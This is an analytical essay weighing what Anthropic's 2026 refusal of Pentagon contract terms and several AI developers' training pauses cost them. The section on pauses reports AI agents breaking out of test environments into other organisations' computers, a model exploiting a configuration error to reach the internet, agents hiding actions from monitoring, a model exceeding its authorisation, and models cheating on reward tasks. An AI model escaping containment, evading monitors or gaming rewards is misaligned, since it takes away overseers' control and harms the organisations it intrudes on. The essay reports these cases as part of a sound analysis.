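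In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. From 4 December, Amodei and Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, exchanged polite emails and draft wording. On 9 January 2026, the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

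Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", according to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. A *supply-chain risk designation* bars a supplier's products from certain government systems and contracts. Hegseth said he might instead get Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs.

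Amodei published his refusal on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military.

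### What Anthropic refused

Amodei (2026) gave different grounds for the two exceptions in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (the administration's name for the Department of Defense). He objected to mass domestic surveillance on principle, calling it incompatible with democratic values. He also argued that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a clause permitting every lawful use would have let it use a capable model to assemble them into a detailed picture of anybody's life.

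Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human, mostly because he considered today's models too unreliable. He wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" and that Anthropic had offered to help make them reliable. He also wanted oversight and guardrails that do not exist yet. If models improved and proper oversight were in place, Anthropic could drop this exception without contradicting itself.

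Anthropic's refusal did not cover most military work. Amodei listed intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's existing uses and wanted them to continue. He supported foreign intelligence work and called the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy. Anthropic's red lines would do little to satisfy someone who opposes all military AI, but a narrow limit can still be sincere.

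The two limits were also hard to enforce. On military systems they existed only as contract terms. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude, and could not alter a model or shut it down after delivering it. If the Pentagon had signed the exceptions and then ignored them, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a leak. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had also built safeguards into the models, and a model can learn in training to refuse some requests. But most of the protection would have come from military lawyers and officers obeying a contract. That protection has some value, since officials generally try to follow agreements their department has signed.

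### Two laws and two courts

On 4 March, Anthropic received notice that Hegseth had designated it under two laws. It filed two lawsuits on 9 March, one in California and one in the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit).

Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The law at issue concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a national security system. The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic had a back door into models it had delivered. Lin noted that Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security days before he declared it a danger. On the morning of 4 March, after Hegseth had signed the designation, Michael was still emailing Amodei about a contract, writing that "we are very close here". Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully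 punished Anthropic for criticising it in public.

The D.C. Circuit took a different view from the start. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reported that three judges refused on 8 April to suspend the second designation while the case continued. On 25 September the same judges upheld it two to one. The law behind that designation covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the majority did not require hostile intent. The majority found it enough that Claude had refused some questions from researchers at one agency, and that Hegseth could reasonably worry about a refusal during a military operation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because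 she thought this law required malice too.

Lawyers disagree about the ruling. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warned that the majority's reasoning could apply to a logistics firm that refuses to send staff into a war zone without protection. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration that had supported the government in court, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier who can withhold critical technology, or attach conditions to it, creates a risk in war whatever its intentions. Even if that is right, the Pentagon may not have needed a designation, because it could have bought from another supplier.

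On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). About eight months after the designation, a Pentagon spokesperson told MeriTalk that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products.

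The two courts also disagreed about why the government acted against Anthropic, which affects how much of the damage can be attributed to the company's red lines. The D.C. Circuit thought the Pentagon acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, which would make the designation partly a result of keeping the limits. Lin thought the government was punishing Anthropic's public statements, and found it plausible that officials would have quietly made a deal once the punishment was over. If she is right, much of the damage came from Anthropic's separate decision to argue its case in public, and a company that refused in private might have lost only a contract.

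### What Anthropic lost

The Pentagon contract was small relative to Anthropic's revenue. It was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. According to Harris and Cho, Anthropic said in February that its revenue was running at $14 billion a year, so the contract was equal to at most about 0.7% of that. They found only one other federal contract with the company on the government's spending website, an $18,960 award from the State Department.

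The designation threatened far more, because many of Anthropic's customers also sell to the government. Lin found it undisputed that defence contractors had begun reviewing their use of Claude and that many were looking to end it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Companies that had built products on Claude also became cautious. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026) reported that the design software company Figma told investors in May that the dispute could harm its sales to federal agencies.

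Anthropic's own estimates were much larger. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* quoted a court filing in which the finance chief, Krishna Rao, said that hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue from Pentagon-related work alone was at risk, and that the government's actions could reduce revenue across the whole business by "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic's lawyer said at a hearing on 10 March that more than 100 business customers had expressed doubts and that a financial company had paused talks on a $50 million contract, ArcaMax reported.

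These figures deserve some weight because Rao gave his to a court, where a false statement can be punished. But they are forecasts by a company that needed to convince a judge it faced serious harm. Four days before Anthropic sued, Amodei (2026) had assured customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the "vast majority" of them were unaffected. Both statements can be true, since Amodei was describing the legal reach of the designation and Rao was predicting how nervous customers would react to everything the government had announced. But Anthropic also had a reason to minimise the damage when talking to customers.

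Most of the forecast loss depended on the measures staying in force, but Lin blocked them within a month. The D.C. Circuit's ruling revived part of the risk. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reported that the Pentagon had earlier asked contractors to certify that they were not using Anthropic's products, and that it might now enforce the exclusion more strictly. The designation the court upheld covers only contractors' work on Pentagon contracts. As of mid-October, Steptoe noted, the Pentagon had not posted the formal order it needs to apply the exclusion broadly. Anthropic still warned investors in its share prospectus that government actions could cost it revenue and damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

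It is less clear whether the losses include a second clash with the government. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In response, Anthropic switched both off for all customers until the department lifted the restriction on 30 June. Officials may have been harsher because of the February dispute, or they may have worried only about the models' ability to find and exploit software flaws. Other parts of the government were working with Anthropic on Mythos that spring, which makes simple revenge a less likely explanation.

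### What it gained

Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store on 28 February, two days after Amodei's refusal. Harris and Cho connect this to the dispute and mention reports that people uninstalled ChatGPT after OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon. The timing makes the connection convincing, but it doesn't show how the dispute affected profit.

The refusal may also have helped Anthropic recruit. A group of 38 people working at major AI companies supported its side in court, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacities, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. This support is good evidence that people Anthropic wants to hire sympathize with it, though it does little to show that any of them applied for a job.

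The ledger below separates what records or undisputed evidence establish ("documented") from what Anthropic asserts ("claimed") and what one can only reason towards ("inferred").

| Item | Size | Status |
|---|---|---|
| **Losses** | | |
| Pentagon contract | Up to $200 million over two years | Documented as a ceiling; the sum actually lost is unknown |
| Partner's switch to a rival model for federal work | Part of a multimillion-dollar annual contract | Documented |
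| Paused talks with a financial company | $50 million | Claimed |
| Pentagon-related revenue in 2026 | Hundreds of millions of dollars | Claimed, as a forecast |
| All revenue in 2026 | Multiple billions of dollars | Claimed, as a forecast if the measures stood |
| Two lawsuits | Unknown, probably small beside revenue | Inferred |
| Restrictions on two models in June | 18 days of lost sales | Documented, but the link to the refusal is inferred |
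| **Gains** | | |
| Top place in Apple's chart | Unknown profit | Documented as a ranking |
| Customers who admire the refusal | Unknown | Inferred |
| Easier recruitment | Unknown | Inferred |

Anthropic's revenue grew after the refusal, but that growth may not be a gain from refusing, because Anthropic also released new models in these months and demand for AI was growing anyway. Its annual rate passed $47 billion in May, more than three times the February figure. Quarterly revenue then rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter to $16.96 billion in the third, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

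Anthropic's published revenue is not enough to determine whether the refusal gained or lost it money. That also requires an estimate of what it would have earned if it had accepted the Pentagon's terms. If it would have earned $17.5 billion in the third quarter, the refusal cost it about $540 million that quarter, even though revenue rose by $5.4 billion. If it would have earned $16.5 billion, the refusal brought in about $460 million.

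People rarely make this mistake when the news is bad. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz called the third quarter disappointing and attributed it to complaints about several Claude models, a strong new model from OpenAI and perhaps the season, but not to the Pentagon. If model quality explains why Anthropic's growth slowed in the summer, it probably explains much of the growth in the spring too.

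Anthropic could get closer to an answer by dividing its business customers into those that sell to the federal government and similar ones that do not. If, to use invented figures, spending by the first group had grown by 20% after February and spending by the second by 35%, the 15-percentage-point gap would be a reasonable estimate of the damage among government suppliers. The comparison would miss customers that the refusal attracted in both groups.

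The size of a sacrifice also has little to do with how much attention it gets. In his February statement, Amodei claimed that Anthropic had given up "several hundred million dollars" by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If that is right, the cutoff cost more than the Pentagon contract was worth. Yet no cabinet secretary denounced Anthropic for it, and it did not send Claude to the top of the download chart.

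### What the rivals accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's post. Harris and Cho report that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on its classified systems. These suppliers almost certainly accepted an "any lawful use" clause, because Hegseth had ordered one in every AI contract and Amodei wrote that the Pentagon would contract only with companies that agreed to one.

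OpenAI says it has red lines much like Anthropic's, including no mass domestic surveillance and no use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. It published contract extracts to support this. They allow the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

OpenAI's clause on weapons adds very little to existing rules. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not ban weapons that choose their own targets. The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive. If it removed a requirement for human control, OpenAI's limit would weaken too, unless the contract kept the old version. Anthropic's exception would have applied whatever the department's policy was.

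OpenAI obtained more on surveillance. After several days of criticism, it announced additional wording that bars the Pentagon from intentionally using OpenAI's models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. Amodei had cited such purchases as his example of something legal that should worry people, so this limit appears to go beyond existing law. However, the word "intentionally" leaves room for information about Americans that the Pentagon collects while looking for something else.

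OpenAI also argues that its arrangement protects the limits better than a contract alone. It runs its models in the cloud, keeps control of its own safety systems and involves staff with security clearances. If those staff can see enough of how the models are used, OpenAI might notice a breach that Anthropic would have missed. In an internal memo that leaked in early March, Amodei called the safety layer "safety theater" and said that much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon had been saying was lies. He then apologised for the tone and said that the memo did not reflect his considered views.

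Google and xAI have disclosed much less about their terms. Google had deleted its pledge against weapons work a year earlier, so the clause did not conflict with any such published promise. On the day Amodei published his refusal, more than 100 Google employees asked the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, for limits similar to Anthropic's, Fortune reported.

The rivals' behaviour suggests that Anthropic's limits met the separating condition in signalling theory, because other companies could have copied the refusal but did not think it worthwhile. OpenAI is the best comparison because it settled on the same day. The companies that agreed later had already seen the government punish Anthropic, so they had more reason to expect harm from refusing than Anthropic had in February. They could also expect to pick up its business.

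A company that accepts the clause may still have principles. Its leaders may sincerely believe that elected officials and courts should decide what the military does with a lawful product, and that a software supplier should not add its own rules. Anthropic's refusal may also have helped OpenAI get some of the wording on surveillance in its contract. The Pentagon agreed to that wording during the public row that the refusal had started, when both OpenAI and the Pentagon had reason to calm people down.

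### Google leaves Project Maven

The best-known earlier refusal came from Google, whose work on Project Maven, a drone-footage programme, led to staff protests in 2018. Around 4,000 employees signed a letter against the work and about a dozen resigned. On 1 June 2018 Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it ended the following year.

The contract was tiny for Google. According to internal emails that journalists obtained, it was worth about $15 million at first, with hopes that such work might grow to $250 million a year. Those sums are about 0.01% and 0.2% of the $137 billion in revenue that Google's parent company had in 2018. If Google had kept the contract, it would also have risked losing engineers it had spent years recruiting, so leaving may well have saved it money.

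In October 2018, Google also withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its new AI principles, but added that it lacked some of the government certifications the contract required. If Google would have lost anyway because it lacked those certifications, its principles cost it almost nothing in this case, and it would be wrong to credit it with giving up $10 billion.

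Google's Maven decision is much weaker evidence of commitment than Anthropic's refusal, even though both companies turned down military work that they considered wrong or unwise. Google gave way to employees it needed, who wanted it to stop the work, while Anthropic held to its limits against a customer that wanted it to continue and had the power to punish it. Google also finished the work it had agreed to do, and the government did not blacklist it. The decision did not last, since Google was supplying AI for classified systems eight years later.

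### Principle, bargaining or brand

Accepting a risk shows what a company values, rather than bad judgement, only if the company knew about the risk. Anthropic knew much about the risks by 26 February. Hegseth had told its leaders about the designation and the wider ban on 24 February. In his statement, Amodei listed the threats, including use of the Defense Production Act, and wrote that they "do not change our position".

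He may not have believed that the government would carry them out. He pointed out that no American company had ever received the label, and Anthropic probably expected to win in court. But even after heavy discounting for those doubts, the threatened loss was larger than the value of the contract. Suppose Anthropic saw a 50% chance that Hegseth would act, a 40% chance that the courts would let the measures stand, and $3 billion of lost revenue if they did. The expected loss is 0.5 × 0.4 × $3 billion, or $600 million, six times what the contract could bring in each year. These numbers are invented, and Rao's estimates date from after the refusal. An internal forecast from before 26 February would be much better evidence of what the company thought it was risking.

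The gains were harder to foresee than the losses. Anthropic could expect some admiration, but it could hardly have expected to top Apple's chart, which also depended on OpenAI signing a deal at a very bad time for its reputation. This counts against the theory that the refusal was a profitable branding decision from the start. A company mainly interested in its image could have looked for a less risky way to improve it than provoking its own government.

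Critics in the administration nonetheless believed Anthropic had refused for the sake of its brand. Hegseth called the refusal "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael accused Anthropic of using the negotiations for public relations. Amodei had discussed surveillance and autonomous weapons in a long essay in January and a newspaper interview in February. But these public statements don't establish Anthropic's motive, because a company might go public to win customers, to put pressure on the Pentagon, or to make it embarrassing to back down later.

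There is better evidence that Anthropic was bargaining and misjudged how far it could go. It told Fortune (2026) that it was not walking away from the negotiations, and the two sides were still exchanging drafts a week after the refusal. Michael also testified that in December, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception to a red line. If his account is accurate, the limits were less absolute than they sounded in public, because Anthropic was claiming the right to be asked about a use rather than ruling it out.

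A company can bargain and still act on principle, however. Anthropic gave way on most of its restrictions and kept two, as a negotiator would if there were a few things it would not concede. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and a bluffing negotiator would not want to make leaving easier. On 5 March he wrote that the recent talks had covered ways to serve the Pentagon that respected both exceptions. The draft that Michael thought was "very close" could show whether Anthropic was holding to them. If it contained both in full, the Pentagon had been about to accept what it publicly called intolerable, but if it reduced them to a promise to obey the law, Anthropic had been about to give up its red lines a week after refusing to.

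The evidence best fits a sincere but narrow refusal by a company that hoped until the end to keep its customer. Anthropic has since held to both exceptions through the designation, the defeat in September and the Pentagon's departure. That persistence is weaker evidence of sincerity than the refusal in February. By March, Anthropic's stand had won it new users and the support of many AI researchers, and retreating would have lost it much of that goodwill. In February it had little such goodwill to lose, and accepting the Pentagon's terms would have been the easier choice.

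## Pausing training and slowing self-improvement: what the delays of 2026 cost

When a company slows down, outsiders have to guess what the lost time was worth, whereas a contract it turns down has a known price. Several American developers paused training or held models back in 2026, often after their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists incidents of this kind that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed between July and September.

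### OpenAI stops training twice

*Reinforcement learning* (RL) is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the company rewards good results. In August, OpenAI paused RL for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the Hugging Face break-in and early signs that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

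OpenAI also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The company checked these workloads one at a time before letting them restart, and many were still waiting on 19 August. Smaller training runs continued, but OpenAI held back its largest planned RL run until 28 August, as it later wrote in *Path to Astra*.

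The second pause began around 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that RL training and internal use of the company's frontier models resumed on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and fixed the flaws they found.

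Most of what the public knows about both pauses comes from OpenAI. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research had reviewed its internal systems earlier in the year and found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

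Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". They gave no figure, and the cost depends on what the company did with its chips. On 11 September, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 Pro plan because Astra was straining its computing capacity. If the chips that normally train models could also serve customers during the shortage, OpenAI recovered some of the cost; otherwise, expensive hardware sat idle while the company turned subscribers away.

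Both pauses are fairly weak evidence of commitment, whatever they cost. A company that cared only about profit would also have stopped after its models escaped, because another break-in could bring lawsuits and investigations. OpenAI had to inform more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. The breadth of the pauses is better evidence. A company doing the minimum might have repaired the faulty environment and left its other training running, but OpenAI stopped training all of its most capable models in September. The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning* reported that Altman had promised in August that OpenAI would "act unilaterally" until the industry agreed on shared standards.

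### Models held back from customers

Outsiders can check a cancelled release more easily than a paused training run, because they can see whether the product comes out. In late September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

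OpenAI kept selling GPT-6 Astra during those seven weeks, so it lost only the extra sales from the upgrade. It also had a commercial reason to wait, since few businesses want software that exceeds its permissions. The company does not seem to have fallen far behind. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claimed that the replacement beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's statement that the replacement was also the first model it had released outside the company at the High level for AI self-improvement.

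Anthropic held its Mythos model back for longer, from February to June. In October, Amodei wrote, as quoted by Tech Trenches, that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company wrote that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. An RL environment is a simulated workplace where a model practises tasks, so pausing the riskier ones slows training in some skills without stopping it.

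Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. The example also helped his argument, since he was implying that the industry did not need a general slowdown. To estimate what the delay cost Meta, an outsider would need the original launch date and some evidence that the model would otherwise have been ready to sell.

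| Delay | What stopped | What continued | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | RL on the latest models meant for release | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of the most capable models | Sales of existing models, security testing | 11 days |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | The release | Sales of GPT-6 Astra, work on a successor | Never released; successor after about seven weeks |
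| Anthropic, Mythos | General release | Sales of other Claude models | February to June |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk RL environments, outside cyber evaluations | Other training | Several weeks |
| Anthropic, next model | Pretraining | Security and alignment work, sales of existing models | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Anthropic, new frontier models | General release | Sales of existing models | Until Anthropic is better at detecting misuse |

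### What Amodei's essays commit Anthropic to

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face break-in had persuaded him that a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly could do catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months. He argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability would give researchers time to make them much safer.

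He wrote that pacing means taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm it, and that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His three steps were embedded evaluators, coordination between companies in democratic countries, and coordination between governments. Anthropic committed itself only to the first. He expected coordinated pacing to give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is plausible. A delay that every rival shares leaves each company in roughly the same position as before, so only what Anthropic does alone can show that it will accept a disadvantage.

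The November essay also described steps that Anthropic was taking alone. The six-week delay applied to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, and Anthropic would extend it if it was unsatisfied with its progress by January. The company had also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, The Straits Times reported. It had paused general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei called the setbacks in launching models "costly delays", as quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

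In the passage Häggström reproduces, Amodei was more tentative about the 14-day waiting period, calling it "a first small step" that Anthropic would adopt "as an experiment". The wait is about a sixth to a quarter of the 60 to 90 days he wants the law to require. Calling it an experiment makes it easier to abandon, because a company can end an experiment without breaking its word. But the experiment could also be useful if Anthropic published the start and end of each wait and an estimate of how much research it had delayed. Other companies could then estimate how much a 60-day wait would delay their own research.

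Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt from the wait. The exemption makes sense because a large part of the purpose of waiting is to study the new model, but the same work can also make a model more capable. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is improving its RL environments and pretraining data to make its models better aligned. Suppose a new model finds 500 practice tasks in which Claude can earn rewards by cheating, and engineers repair them. Anthropic could reasonably classify the repairs as safety work, though they should make the next Claude more honest and probably better at the tasks too.

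Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* a few hours after Amodei's essay. They proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, which could be relaxed as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. They wanted companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. They also wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, but the essay announced no new delay.

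OpenAI took one concrete step by publishing its models' *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word of a text. It considers these figures commercially sensitive, so publishing them may cost it something. But they are not very useful for enforcing a limit. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reported that OpenAI's chief scientist had admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. It also noted that the essay did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

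### How long are 14 days and six weeks?

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because, he said, leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He put the usual American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months.

The delays can also be compared with the time between one Anthropic model and the next. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reported, citing METR's investigation of the company, that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, one in July, one in August–September and one in September–October. The midpoints of these periods are about 38 days apart on average.

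| Compared with | 14 days | Six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Interval between recent internal models, about 38 days | 37% | 111% |
| A lead of three months over an American rival | 15% | 46% |
| A lead of six months over Chinese developers | 8% | 23% |
| A lead of 12 months over Chinese developers | 4% | 12% |

A six-week delay is a large part of any lead Anthropic has over OpenAI or Google. The comparison with internal models probably makes the delay look larger than it is, because a company can train several models from one round of pretraining. If Anthropic pretrains a new base model every six months, the delay is about 23% of that interval.

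The percentages for the 14-day wait overstate its effect for a different reason. Researchers don't stop working for two weeks, but carry on with the previous model. Suppose the new model would make research *s* times as fast as the old one does. In 14 days with the old model, researchers finish work that would have taken 14/*s* days with the new one, so the wait delays them by

14 × (1 − 1/*s*) days.

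If the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, the delay is about 4.7 days. The same formula works for the longer waits that Amodei wants the law to impose:

| How much faster the new model makes research | Delay from a 14-day wait | From 60 days | From 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2.3 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 1.5 times | 4.7 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
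| 10 times | 12.6 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The first row is probably closest to Anthropic's present situation. METR estimated that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed over a year. More than one new model contributed to that speedup, along with other factors, so a single model probably adds much less than a doubling. If so, the wait sets Anthropic back two or three days per model, and less if it overlaps with testing the company would have done anyway.

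Häggström reached 84 days by assuming six more generations of Claude before Anthropic loses control, with a complete stop of 14 days in each. He considered that generous to Amodei, and at today's speeds it is very generous, because six waits of 2.3 days total only two weeks. But he was describing a period in which recursive self-improvement has taken off, and if each new model then made research ten times as fast, the six waits would total about 76 days, close to his figure.

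The wait therefore slows Anthropic little now and would slow it much more in the situation the wait is meant for. If a model could build its successor in two days, a 14-day wait would stretch each cycle from 2 days to 16. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which stops a chain reaction from running away. The comparison fits, but Anthropic can drop the wait itself, and it would gain the most from doing so when self-improvement was fastest. Its willingness to wait two weeks in December 2026 is weak evidence that it would wait when two weeks meant giving up seven generations of models.

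Häggström's main objection, which does not depend on the arithmetic, is that a company on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do. He would prefer a much longer unilateral wait, but if Amodei is right about authoritarian states, that might make the world less safe.

### What six weeks cost in money

Multiplying a company's daily revenue by the number of days gives an easy but possibly misleading estimate of what a delay costs. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion works out at about $186 million a day, or $7.8 billion over 42 days.

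This figure greatly overstates what the delay cost, because Anthropic went on selling its existing models. Tech Trenches points out that the company had released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. Anthropic lost only the profit that the next model would have added. If that model would have raised sales by 10%, and half of the extra revenue would have been profit, six weeks without it cost about $390 million. Both percentages are invented, but any realistic choice gives a figure far below $7.8 billion. The calculation that produced $7.8 billion would also give a huge loss for the Mythos delay, although Anthropic's revenue rate more than tripled while it was holding that model back.

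A better estimate would be

extra profit per day from the new model × days of delay + profit lost later because customers left + cost of idle chips and staff − savings and benefits from the delay.

The second item could exceed the others, because a customer who moves to OpenAI when Anthropic's new model is late may rebuild its software around OpenAI's products and stay for years. The benefits of the delay could also be large, since theft of the model's weights could cost Anthropic much more than six weeks of sales. Most of the lost sales would come well into 2027, when the postponed model would otherwise have reached customers, so outsiders can learn very little about those losses from Anthropic's results for late 2026.

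Anthropic could estimate the first item from earlier launches. It could compare customers' spending in the six weeks before and after it released Opus 5.5, then subtract the growth it had expected without a new model. For the second, it could measure how much work customers with several suppliers move to a rival that releases a better model. Outsiders rarely have these records, but they could ask whether Anthropic lowered its internal sales forecast when it decided on the delay. If it left the forecast unchanged, its managers did not expect to lose much.

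### Was it a real delay?

A company can postpone a training run with little effect on when it reaches a new level of capability. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers create AI above a specified level of capability. By that definition, starting a training run later matters only if a capability arrives later as a result. Suppose Anthropic had planned to train from mid-November to mid-March. If it started six weeks late but used the time to find a more efficient method, it might finish in late March, and the six-week delay would have slowed its progress by only about ten days.

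The cost of the delay depends partly on what Anthropic did with the chips and staff it had set aside. It first moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams responsible for pretraining, RL and running its models. According to Mathur, it is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. These moves are probably the best evidence that the delay slowed capabilities research, because these people would otherwise have been making models more powerful. There is less evidence about the chips, which Anthropic may have used to serve customers, run safety experiments or improve its existing models. Only improving existing models would shorten the delay in capability.

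The delay would also be weak evidence if late chips or unfinished data would have prevented a November start anyway. The share prospectus of 26 October makes this less likely because, according to Tech Trenches, Anthropic told investors in it that it had chosen the delay to protect its weights from theft. But a company can truthfully say it chose a delay for security even if it knows that something else would have held it up for part of the time.

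Anthropic may have had to delay for security reasons, which would make the delay partly ordinary self-protection. It found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Its model weights are among its most valuable possessions, and any sensible business would hesitate to create better ones before it could protect them. Amodei says that no incident or credible suspicion of one prompted the delay, and that the company acted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". If that is accurate, the delay is better evidence of commitment than OpenAI's two pauses, because fewer companies would slow down before something had gone wrong.

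A delay also does more harm if rivals use the time to get ahead. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and claims that the last, Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents, according to Freedom Bunker. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra beats Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost. These are the companies' own comparisons, but they suggest that Anthropic slowed down without a comfortable lead.

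Anthropic would have faced the Google and OpenAI releases in November even without the delay, because the postponed model would still have been in training. Evidence that rivals gained from the delay should appear later, for instance if large customers sign long contracts with Google in the weeks when the next Claude would have been on sale. If Anthropic knew it was losing such customers and still extended the delay in January, that would be stronger evidence of commitment than anything it did in November.

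### What embedded evaluators can check

Amodei called embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported in October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and the company's practices, but it can demand narrowly defined redactions. METR can object to these in public without revealing the redacted material.

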